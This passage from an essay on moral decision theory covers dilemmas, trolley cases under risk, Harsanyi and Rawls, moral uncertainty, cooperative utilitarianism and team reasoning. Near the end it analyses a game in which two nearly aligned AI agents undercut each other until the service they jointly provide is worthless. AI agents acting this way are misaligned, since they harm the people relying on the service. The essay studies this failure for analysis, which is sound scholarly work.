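The payoffs were given in every game so far. An agent whose moral duties conflict, as the haulage agent's may, has to work out its own payoffs before it can apply any decision theory.

### Dilemmas in the strict sense

Philosophers reserve the term "moral dilemma" for a narrow class of hard choices. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent faces one when:

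- it ought to do A and it also ought to do B,
- it can do either,
- it can't do both, and
- neither obligation overrides the other.

Plato described a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. That case fails the last condition, because preventing harm clearly matters more than returning property on time. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with a mother who depends on him, is harder to judge. The hardest case to explain away is in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and will kill both if she refuses. Her duty to save a child applies equally to each of them, so neither obligation overrides the other.

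Two widely accepted principles turn any such case into a contradiction:

1. The agent ought to do A.
2. The agent ought to do B.
3. The agent can't do both.
4. If an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, it ought to do both. (This is the agglomeration principle.)
5. If an agent ought to do something, it can do it. ("Ought" implies "can".)
6. By lines 1, 2 and 4, the agent ought to do both.
7. By lines 5 and 6, the agent can do both, which contradicts line 3.

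Among philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas, E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought implies can", while Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen gave up agglomeration. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen considers Williams's solution too crude because it rejects every use of agglomeration. He would make agglomeration conditional on "ought implies can".

Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist keep both principles and deny that lines 1 and 2 can both be true if line 3 is true. On their view, Sophie ought to save one child or the other, and does no wrong whichever she saves. We already think this way about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers.

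A second argument against dilemmas doesn't use agglomeration, so repairing that principle doesn't answer it. If doing B rules out doing A, and the agent ought to do B, then it seems that the agent ought not to do A. But in a dilemma the agent also ought to do A, so the same act is both obligatory and wrong. A believer in dilemmas must reject either the principle that obligations extend to what they necessarily involve or the principle that no act can be both obligatory and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these principles as harder to give up than "ought implies can" and agglomeration.

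Williams and Ruth Marcus also appealed to guilt. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, and we would think less of her if she didn't. If guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, she does wrong either way. But an army medic who amputates a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will feel terrible without having done anything wrong. Some painful feeling is appropriate in both cases, and calling Sophie's feeling guilt rather than regret assumes that she did wrong, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

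An agent that maximises expected utility never faces a strict dilemma. With a finite list of options, either one has the highest expected utility or several tie, and in a tie the agent may choose any of them. Opponents of dilemmas give this answer to Sophie's case, so anyone who models a moral agent this way has already sided with them. The model can still allow for duties that remain after the choice. W. D. Ross held that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person she promised.

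### A trolley case in a table

In Philippa Foot's trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Suppose the agent is unsure whether anyone is on the side track, and gives this probability p:

| | Someone on the side track (p) | Nobody there (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley | Agent kills one | Nobody dies |
| Stand by | Five die | Five die |

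A utilitarian needs a value for each outcome and a value for p. If only the number of deaths matters, turning the trolley leads to p deaths on average and standing by leads to five, so the agent should turn it even if p is 1.

Someone who holds an absolute constraint against killing the innocent first has to specify which acts count as killing in the relevant sense. Many people think that pushing a man in front of a trolley counts but that turning a trolley away from five people doesn't. If turning it does count, she must stand by when p is 1, however many people are on the main track. The constraint doesn't settle what to do when p is between 0 and 1, so she has to specify that too.

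A threshold constraint against killing gives way once enough lives are at stake, so anyone who accepts one must say how many lives are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* suggests representing a constraint that gives way at 1,000 lives by treating killing someone as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. If p is the probability that turning the trolley kills someone, turning it has an expected utility of −1,000p, while standing by and letting five people die has an expected utility of −5. The agent should turn the trolley only if p is below 0.5%.

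### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The utilitarian calculation adds up effects on different people. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to do this but gave no argument for adding rather than combining the effects in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi offered one in 1955. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it, his aggregation theorem has three premises about a fixed group of people:

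1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies those axioms too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the ex ante Pareto principle. "Ex ante" means that it compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome.)

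It follows that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when it has a higher sum of expected utilities, with each person's utilities on a suitable scale. The choice of scales determines how much weight each person gets. Mongin (1994) states a version with a weaker third premise, that lotteries equally good for everyone are equally good overall. Overall utility is then still a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant.

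Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Consider two ways of using a coin:

- *Together:* on heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- *Apart:* on heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

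Each person has a 50% chance of the better fruit either way, so by the third premise the two lotteries are equally good. By the second premise, the overall utility of each lottery is the average over heads and tails. If W is overall utility, and W is zero when both get coconuts, then

½ W(both get their fruit) = ½ W(only Ann does) + ½ W(only Bob does)

Doubling both sides gives a sum. When only Ann's fruit varies, the overall ranking must match hers, so W(only Ann does) is a fixed weight times her utility for an apple. The same holds for Bob.

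In the coin example, Ann and Bob always end up equally well off under *Together* and never do under *Apart*. An egalitarian who values equality for its own sake will therefore prefer *Together*, even though it improves neither person's prospects. She can reject the third premise for lotteries while accepting it for outcomes that are certain.

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to the second premise concerns fairness. Suppose that Ann and Bob have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. Giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as handing it to Ann. But the toss seems better, because it gives Bob a chance.

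The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss differs from being passed over without one, so the unfairness to Bob can count as part of the outcome, and the axioms then allow a preference for the toss. But expected utility theory assumes that an outcome's utility doesn't depend on how likely the alternatives were. The axioms also forbid far fewer patterns of choice if outcomes can include facts about what might have happened.

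Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted John Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent rankings of lotteries and may not be proportional to well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ann has 100 units of well-being and Bob has none, total well-being is 100 and total utility is 10. If each has 36, total well-being is 72 and total utility is 12. Maximising the sum of utilities would favour the equal outcome, which a utilitarian should reject because it has less total well-being.

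Greaves replies that the word "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but nothing fixed what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. Harsanyi used lotteries to give such comparisons a meaning, so he didn't confuse utility with some other definite quantity. Greaves calls the Sen–Weymark critique "a semantic storm in a teacup". In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think their proposal succeeded. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further.

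If Greaves is right, Harsanyi did defend a form of utilitarianism, but one that some opponents of utilitarianism could accept. Someone who wants to give priority to the badly off can measure well-being on the original scale in the square-root example and still agree with every ranking the theorem yields.

The theorem also does not determine the weights, so the haulage agent could accept all three premises and still give the other company's profits so little weight that it would not share its news. Showing that the weights should be equal would require a further argument from impartiality and a way to compare the companies' utilities.

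### Harsanyi and Rawls behind the veil

Harsanyi supplied the impartiality with another argument, in which an observer chooses between societies and has an equal chance of being anyone in the chosen one. John Rawls also asked what people would choose behind such a "veil of ignorance", but the people he imagined don't rely on probabilities. They follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst position is best.

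Suppose a society has two members and can give them utilities of (10, 1) or (4, 4):

| Rule | (10, 1) | (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: average utility | 5.5 | 4 | (10, 1) |
| Rawls: lowest utility | 1 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Nash product: utilities multiplied together | 10 | 16 | (4, 4) |

These are utilities, which already reflect any caution the observer has about risk, so that caution gives no further reason to side with Rawls. Maximin is also more extreme than ordinary caution, since it would still favour (4, 4) if the alternative were (1,000,000, 3.9). Rawls's defenders can answer that he meant the rule for a society's basic institutions, where it would be reckless to gamble with one's whole life when the probabilities are unknown.

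The Nash product, named after John Nash's work on bargaining, is a compromise between the two. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people which of three health policies was the best compromise among three equal groups. In one scenario, one policy cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal policy has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the equal one has a far larger product. When the sum and the product favoured different policies, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product. Earlier experiments had found that people prefer maximising the total to maximin. Together the results suggest that most people's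 intuitions lie between Harsanyi and Rawls, though intuitions about dividing savings on medical visits may not carry over to the design of a society.

### Constraints under risk

Someone who accepts an absolute constraint against killing an innocent person in the trolley case still needs a rule for acts that only might kill one. Huemer (2010) considers three such rules in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. If she tolerates no risk at all, she can't drive a friend to the airport, because she might hit a pedestrian. If she tolerates any risk short of certainty, the constraint will almost never apply. So she will probably want a limit, such as 5%, above which no benefit can justify the risk.

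Frank Jackson and Michael Smith published a problem for such limits in 2006. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. A sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Her moral theory tells her to shoot deliberate killers but never to shoot anyone who is a danger only by accident. Suppose that each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and that her limit is 5%. She may shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

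1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

or 7.84%, so she may not shoot both. If she considers each shot by itself, she will shoot both anyway. But if she could hit both skiers with one bullet, that would be a single act with a 7.84% risk, and the number of bullets surely shouldn't matter.

One proposed repair applies the limit to whole sequences of acts, so that shooting one skier accounts for most of the risk the sniper is allowed. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.005%, a thousandth of the 5% limit. If every conviction carried that much risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 5% after about 1,030 convictions. Counting only each person's own acts doesn't help much, because jurors would then need different standards of proof depending on which trials they had sat on before.

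Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch instead apply the limit to each potential victim. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of wrongful death, so the sniper may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Huemer's counterexample sets the limit at 10% and concerns a soldier who can end a just war in one of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the cities faces more than a 10% risk, so under this rule he should destroy a city.

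Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, applies the limit to each choice separately and counts the single bullet as two choices, because the sniper could have spared either skier. But if she can only shoot both or neither, she faces one choice, with a 7.84% risk, and must let twenty people die. Whether she may fire that bullet therefore depends on whether she could also have shot the skiers one at a time. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive, but thinks an absolutist must accept something at least as strange.

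Tarsney also responds to the complaint that any limit is arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a game. If you did promise, painting is the best possible outcome and going to the game is the worst. If you didn't, the game is more fun. When the chance that you promised is 50% or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some, so you have no good reason to choose the game, whatever your attitude to risk. This argument doesn't apply below 50%, which gives the limit a principled basis in this simple case. But 50% is far too lax a limit for killing, and Tarsney leaves stricter limits to other arguments.

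Huemer would give up absolute constraints. If certainly killing an innocent person has a finite moral weight, a 4% chance of doing so can have 4% of that weight. The weight against shooting both skiers is then twice the weight against shooting one, and the benefit is also twice as large, so the paradox disappears. For instance, if killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 100 people die, each shot is as bad as letting 4 people die, but it saves 10. The objection to this view is that it lets a large enough benefit justify certainly killing an innocent person.

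A bounded utility function avoids that problem. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and that killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Then no number of lives saved justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10% of killing one. But the bound implies that saving one more person matters less and less as the number already saved grows, which is hard to defend from that person's point of view.

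Programmers who want to build ranked duties into an artificial agent face the same choice. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 trolley-style test environments for agents that learn by trial and error. In one, the agent can let a trolley kill five people, flip a switch so that it kills three others, or push a bystander into its path, which kills only him. One ranking puts "avoid personal harm" above "minimise harm" by giving them weights of 200 and 1. Flipping the switch then scores highest, but pushing the bystander does if the ranking is reversed. Because the weights are finite, the ranking isn't absolute, and a policy with a less than 0.5% chance of pushing someone could still score higher if it reduced the deaths from five to none.

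### Uncertainty about which moral theory is right

The sniper was unsure about the skiers but sure of her moral theory. An agent can also be unsure which moral theory is correct, even when it knows all the relevant facts. Suppose it can break a promise to help a stranger. It has 60% credence in a welfare theory, under which breaking the promise scores +4, and 40% credence in a duty theory, under which breaking it scores −10. Keeping the promise scores 0 under both.

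One proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, treating moral theories like any other uncertain states of the world. Breaking the promise is then worth

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.6

so the agent should keep it. Under the rival rule, "my favourite theory", the agent follows whichever theory it finds most probable. That is the welfare theory, so it breaks the promise.

"My favourite theory" does not account for how much is at stake on the other theories, and its recommendation depends on whether the agent counts similar versions of a theory as one theory or several. Suppose the welfare theory comes in two versions that give slightly different priority to the worst off, and the agent has 30% credence in each. Breaking the promise is still better on both versions, but the duty theory now has the highest credence, at 40%, so the agent keeps the promise. Johan Gustafsson, who once defended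 the rule, has since abandoned it because it can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation than another available series on every theory the agent takes seriously.

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject both rules. They hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral theory and on its information about the facts, but not on its moral beliefs. Weatherson adds that any rule for moral uncertainty invites doubt about that rule, then about the rule for handling that doubt, and so on. Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rival rules eventually agree on the best option as the agent considers more levels of doubt. But an agent still has to act, and telling it to follow the true theory doesn't help if it can't find out which theory is true.

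The hardest problem for maximising expected choiceworthiness is comparing scores across theories. A von Neumann–Morgenstern scale has no fixed unit, so the duty theory's ranking of options and lotteries would be the same if breaking the promise scored −5 instead of −10. The expected score would then be 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, and the agent should now break the promise, even though neither theory has changed.

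The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to fix the units:

- *Find common ground.* If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, a unit of welfare can count the same on both. But utilitarian and Kantian theories may share no such unit.
- *Assume a universal scale.* All theories would then be making claims about the same quantity, how choiceworthy an act is. It is unclear that they are, or how anyone could tell which of two theories was right if they differed only in scale.
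- *Equalise the range.* Ted Lockhart suggested that, in every choice, the gap between the best and worst options should be the same size on every theory. In the promise case this gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in favour of breaking it. With only two options, the rule always gives the answer that has more credence behind it, so the stakes drop out again.
- *Equalise the variance.* Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord would give each theory the same spread of scores over all possible options. This requires some way of weighting infinitely many options, and no choice of weights is obviously correct.

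Some theories don't provide scores. A Kantian may hold that murder and lying are both wrong without thinking that one is ten times as wrong as the other. If a theory only ranks options, the agent could use a voting method, treating each theory as a voter.

Expected choiceworthiness is also vulnerable to extreme claims. If the agent had 99% credence in the welfare theory and 1% in a theory that scored breaking the promise at −1,000, the expected score for breaking it would be 3.96 − 10 = −6.04, and the improbable theory would determine the choice.

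Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored a different approach, in which the agent treats its moral theories as players in a bargaining game. Each theory's bargaining power is its credence. In the version based on Nash's work, the agent chooses the option that maximises

(gain on the welfare theory)^0.6 × (gain on the duty theory)^0.4

where the gains are relative to what would happen if the players failed to agree. Suppose the agent must also decide whether to tell a lie that would spare someone a lot of trouble:

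| | Welfare theory | Duty theory |
|---|---|---|
| Break the promise only | 4 | −10 |
| Tell the lie only | 15 | −2 |
| Do both | 19 | −12 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that without an agreement a random draw selects one theory to settle both decisions, with probabilities equal to the agent's credences in the theories. The welfare theory recommends telling the lie and breaking the promise, and the duty theory recommends doing neither, so disagreement is worth 0.6 × 19 = 11.4 on the welfare theory and 0.6 × (−12) = −7.2 on the duty theory. Telling the lie and keeping the promise is the only option in the table that is better than this on both theories, with gains of 3.6 and 5.2. No lottery over the four options gives a higher product of gains, so the agent chooses it. This follows the welfare theory on the lie and the duty theory on the promise, the decisions where each has relatively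 more at stake.

Halving all the duty theory's scores wouldn't change this result, because it would lower every product by the same factor. With the original scores, an agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness would also lie and keep the promise, but after the halving it would lie and break the promise. Bargaining also limits the influence of theories with extreme scores, since a theory with 1% credence has only 1% of the bargaining power, however large its scores.

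But the result depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. If the agent would otherwise do nothing, any deal can only be worse by the duty theory's standards, so the agent would neither lie nor break the promise. The bargaining approach avoids comparing the theories' scales but requires choosing this fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better, and Moore and colleagues report that their case against the Nash product rests on its conservatism.

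## How agents with moral aims can still fail together

An agent that has worked out what it values may have to act alongside others whose values are just as good. The outcome depends on what all of them do, and well-meaning agents can do badly together even if they all want exactly the same thing.

### Two utilitarians with a button each

Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, tests it on two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other. The numbers give the total value of the outcome, which is all that either of them cares about:

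| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If both push, each acts rightly, because the total would fall to 0 if either held back. Each also acts rightly if neither pushes, because pushing alone would lower the total from 6 to 0. Both agents can therefore do what act utilitarianism requires and still miss the best outcome. This is the equilibrium selection problem again, but between players with no conflict of interest.

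It seems obvious that both should push. Regan agrees, but denies that act utilitarianism implies this. On that theory, Whiff acts rightly by not pushing whenever Poof doesn't push, even if it was reasonable to expect Poof to push. Some people argue that because the two agents are in the same position, they must do the same thing, and that the best thing for both to do is push. Regan answers with a second game, in which the total is 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so the best outcome requires them to act differently.

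Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, replied that Regan judged acts by their actual results, but agents have to decide by expected results. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability q, pushing is worth 10q and not pushing is worth 6(1 − q), so he should push when q exceeds 3/8. At q = 1/2, for example, pushing is worth 5 and not pushing is worth 3. Each agent also has reason to expect the other to aim for the best outcome, because that outcome stands out.

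Agents sometimes coordinate on a worse outcome because it stands out. In one of Parfit's examples, two rescuers must each pick one of three options. They save nine people if both pick the first, ten if both pick the second, ten if both pick the third, and nobody if their picks differ. The first is the obvious choice because it is the only option that saves nine, while nothing distinguishes the other two. Parfit also admits that a credible joker could persuade each agent that the other won't push, and then neither would, but he blames the joker rather than the theory.

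This reply mostly settles what Whiff and Poof should do in practice, but it is still odd that both can act rightly while producing the worse result. Parfit accepts this. He would say that they act wrongly together, just as a group can be strong even if each member is weak. In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) objects more generally to treating other people's choices as a fixed part of the world. Many of those people are moral agents too, so moral reasons help determine the circumstances each agent faces.

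### Cooperative utilitarianism

Regan wanted a theory that was "adaptable", meaning that the agents who satisfy it, whoever and however many they are, together produce the best outcome possible given what everyone else does. A rule that requires each agent to do their part in the plan that would be best if everyone followed it is not adaptable, because Whiff would push even when Poof didn't.

Regan proved that no theory can be adaptable if it specifies only which acts to perform. The button case shows why, assuming that the theory always allows an agent at least one act:

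1. Suppose Poof doesn't push. If the theory allowed Whiff to push, he could satisfy it and produce 0, so an adaptable theory must require him not to push.
2. By the same reasoning, it must require Poof not to push if Whiff doesn't.
3. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory.
4. But they have then produced 6 when they could have produced 10, so the theory isn't adaptable after all.

Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, therefore also prescribes how to decide. In outline, each agent should:

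1. be ready to take part in a joint effort to produce the best outcome,
2. identify the others who are willing and able to take part,
3. find out how everyone else is behaving,
4. work out the best plan for the cooperators, given that behaviour, and
5. do its own part in the plan.

An agent that finds no other cooperators does what act utilitarianism requires. If Whiff and Poof both follow the procedure correctly, they identify each other as cooperators and push.

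The outline isn't quite enough, because a willing cooperator can make a mistake. Suppose Poof is willing to cooperate but wrongly concludes that the best plan is for Whiff alone to push. Whiff follows all five steps correctly and pushes, and the total is 0. The full theory therefore requires each agent to check whether any supposed cooperator has made a mistake, exclude those who have, and go through the steps again. Each agent acts only when it finds that the remaining cooperators are about to act too.

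Regan's agents could all stop checking now or all check once more, and the theory doesn't determine which, so Parfit considers it a partial failure. Regan thinks any plausible theory of this kind will leave something similar open, and his agents still reach the best outcome whenever they stop. The bigger difficulty is practical, since people can rarely inspect each other's reasoning. Regan expected them to use a shortened procedure without the repeated checks. Programs that can read each other's code can inspect each other's reasoning more easily, and FairBot's search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate is one way to carry out the second step.

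### Team reasoning

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed a similar idea in game theory. In *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, Petersson (2016) groups them with Regan as theorists who trace such puzzles to the assumption that only individuals are agents. By Bacharach's definition, quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, someone team reasons if she works out the best feasible combination of actions for her whole team and then does her part in it.

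The standard example is Hi-Lo, where two players get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing otherwise. Whiff and Poof are playing a version of this game. Gold explains in *Team Reasoning* that ordinary game theory can recommend choosing high only to a player who expects the other to do so. A team reasoner instead asks "what should we do?" and concludes that both should choose high.

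Team reasoners differ from superrational players, who look for the best strategy that everyone could share. In Regan's second game, that strategy is to push with probability 0.8, which yields 3.2 on average. Team reasoners look instead for the best combination of actions. Two combinations tie for best, each yielding 4, so the team still has to decide who pushes.

In the reference Prisoner's Dilemma, a team that wants the highest total will cooperate. Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what this requires of each member. Bacharach treats coming to think as "we" as a psychological process, encouraged by seeing that both players could gain by cooperating and discouraged by seeing that one could gain by double-crossing the other. Someone who thinks this way does what is best for the group even if others don't. She would cooperate even against a known defector, getting nothing herself, because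 this raises the total from 2 to 4. Sugden's team reasoner acts for the team only if she has some assurance that the others will too.

Neither of them claims to show that joining a team is rational. They think goals belong either to an individual or to a team, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to choose between the two. Susan Hurley suggested choosing whichever unit of agency best serves one's goals, but Gold replies that it is unclear why the individual's goals should decide. The lack of an argument for joining doesn't matter in Hi-Lo, where nobody gains by leaving the team. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player would need one, because each player would gain 1 by leaving.

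The team also needs an aim. If it maximises the average payoff, it may sacrifice a member. For example, if a lone defector in the reference game got 7 instead of 4, the team would do best by having one player defect and the other cooperate, for a total of 7 rather than the 6 from mutual cooperation. Sugden prefers to consider only outcomes in which every player gets more than she could guarantee herself. Each player can guarantee herself 1 in this game, so the team would choose mutual cooperation.

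### Duties to different people

Whiff and Poof share a single aim, but ordinary morality gives people different ones. Parents should put their own children first, for instance, and lawyers their own clients. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that such duties can put conscientious people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two parents who can't communicate can each give either a benefit of 1 to their own child or a benefit of 3 to the other's child. (The numbers are added here, since Parfit only ranks the outcomes.) The row parent's child comes first:

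| | Other parent helps your child | Other parent helps own child |
|---|---|---|
| Help the other's child | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Help your own child | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither parent is selfish, but these are the payoffs of the reference game, so helping one's own child is dominant. If both parents do this duty, each child gets 1 instead of 3. The same can happen to two lawyers representing the prisoners in the original story, governments that put their own citizens first, and the haulage agents if each is loyal to its own company.

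Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when, if everyone successfully follows it, they are certain to achieve each person's aims less well than if nobody had followed it. Act utilitarianism is not self-defeating in this sense, even in Regan's case, because agents who both push also follow it.

Parfit would revise common-sense morality only where it defeats itself. In those cases, everyone should ideally do whatever best achieves the aims of each, so each parent should help the other's child. When some people won't take part, a parent ought to contribute if she believes that enough people will contribute for the contributors' own children to do better than if nobody had.

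Suppose ten families fish the same lake. A family that limits its catch gives up 4 fish and leaves 1 more for each of the ten families, itself included. If k families hold back, each of them is better off by k − 4 fish than if none had, so they gain only if at least five take part. Any one family would still get 3 more fish by not joining. Parfit therefore needs a moral rule and can't rely on the parents' love for their children. But if every family expects fewer than five to hold back, this rule doesn't require any of them to do so. The families can then all comply with it while the fish run out, much as Whiff and Poof can both act rightly without pushing.

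Parfit allows for exceptions. Suppose two parents each have four children in mortal danger, and each parent can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Parents who love their children may be unable to abandon them, and would then save two children between them instead of six. Parfit thinks it is better on the whole that parents have such love, even though fewer children are saved in this case, but he thinks governments have less excuse for this kind of failure.

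A defender of the original duties might say that these results are sad but that one must never act wrongly. Parfit answers that this assumes the duties are correct, which is the point in dispute. He does not assume that only the total good matters, since each parent fails by her own standard, the welfare of her own child. According to Adams (1989), Parfit finds that self-interest, consequentialism and common-sense morality are all self-defeating in some way, but that only common-sense morality thereby fails in its own terms. Self-interest does not, because it was never meant to succeed for a group. A believer in special duties could likewise say that her morality is meant to guide each parent rather than parents collectively. I think this is a serious reply on behalf of an individual parent, but someone who sets the rules for all lawyers, or for every AI agent that a company sells, cannot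 use it, because she is choosing for the group.

### Two nearly aligned agents

Parfit's parents have quite different aims, but Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which a tiny difference in aims is enough to cause the worst outcome. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The overall quality of the service is the lower of the two levels, and people care only about this overall quality. Each agent's utility is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if its own level is the lower one, or 2 if the levels are equal.

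If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The table shows one agent's utility for each level the other might choose. The last row is a mixed strategy that chooses 6 with probability 80%, 4 with probability 10% and 0 with probability 10%:

| Own choice | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
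| 6 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixture | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Choosing 6 is never worse than choosing 7, but is sometimes only equally good. The mixture is better than 7 in every column, so 7 is strictly dominated. Elimination then proceeds as in the smaller traveler's dilemma earlier. With 7 gone, a similar mixture, mostly of 5, dominates 6, and further rounds remove 5, 4, 3 and 2. When only 1 and 0 remain, 0 is better whichever the other agent chooses.

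Both agents therefore choose 0 and get 2 each, and the service is worthless. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that common learning methods would lead to the same outcome if they used only the agent's own utility.

Each agent's utility, considered alone, is never more than 4 away from what people want. Finer quality levels can make that gap as small as one likes, because the agents undercut each other whenever the bonus is more than twice the smallest possible step. If they could adjust quality by 0.01, a bonus of 0.03 would be enough. Two agents can therefore behave badly together even when each is almost perfectly aligned.

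Perfect alignment would remove the incentive to undercut, but both agents choosing 0 would still be an equilibrium, since neither could raise the overall quality alone. Each could still choose 7 without making itself worse off. The game can also represent two agents that perfectly serve two different groups of people whose interests conflict slightly with each other's, which makes it similar to Parfit's cases.

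The example proves that such failures are possible, but how common they are is partly a question for experiments on teams of AI agents. The prediction relies on each agent being sure of the other's rationality through several rounds of elimination. The agents might also be able to use the remedies from earlier sections. For example, under the similarity equilibrium, both choosing 7 is stable if the chance b that the other agent follows a change is at least 1/2.

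### AI that cannot defect

A developer could instead build an AI agent that is unable to defect. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) ask what would happen if people could choose such an agent, which they call "moral AI", to act for them. In their November 2026 model, people meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The payoffs in the reference game are R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, T = 4 for defecting against a cooperator, and S = 0 for cooperating against a defector.

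Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra satisfaction b from mutual cooperation, and nobody can see who is which. If b is 2 and the other player cooperates with probability q, a conditional cooperator values cooperating at 5q and defecting at 4q + (1 − q). She therefore cooperates only if q is at least 1/2. In general the threshold is

κ = (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S)

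where κ is now a probability, not the moral weight of homo moralis. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects, since selfish people always do.

Now each person first chooses either a moral AI or an unconstrained AI, and both players see the choices before acting. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI will cooperate with a moral AI because she knows it will cooperate. So if nobody has adopted moral AI yet, the first adopter gains 4 when she meets another conditional cooperator (5 instead of 1) and loses 1 when she meets a selfish person. Adopting is worthwhile if the share x of conditional cooperators satisfies 4x > 1 − x, or x > 1/5. In general, the cutoff is (P − S)/(R + b − S).

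When x is between 1/5 and 1/2, moral AI therefore produces cooperation that wouldn't happen without it. At x = 0.4, for example, 62.5% of conditional cooperators adopt it, which is a quarter of the population. Excluding the extra satisfaction, the average payoff is then about 1.31 for conditional cooperators and 1.75 for selfish people. Everyone would get 1 without moral AI, so both groups gain, but selfish people gain more because they can exploit the adopters.

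Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher material payoff gradually becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, and fewer of those who remain find moral AI worth using. Their share of the population falls towards 20%, where adoption reaches zero and everyone defects again. Without moral AI, everyone would have defected from the start, but 40% of the population would still be conditional cooperators.

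Small imperfections move this end point in opposite directions. If people can see the other side's choice of AI only 80% of the time, the commitment is worth less, so adoption stops earlier, when the share is 25%. If the constraint fails 10% of the time, adopters occasionally get to defect, so moral AI remains attractive until the share falls to about 19%.

Letting players refuse partners can change the result. Suppose that after seeing each other's AI, either player can decline to play, in which case both get a payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people choose it too, because otherwise nobody will play with them. Everyone gets 3, and conditional cooperators are no longer at a disadvantage.

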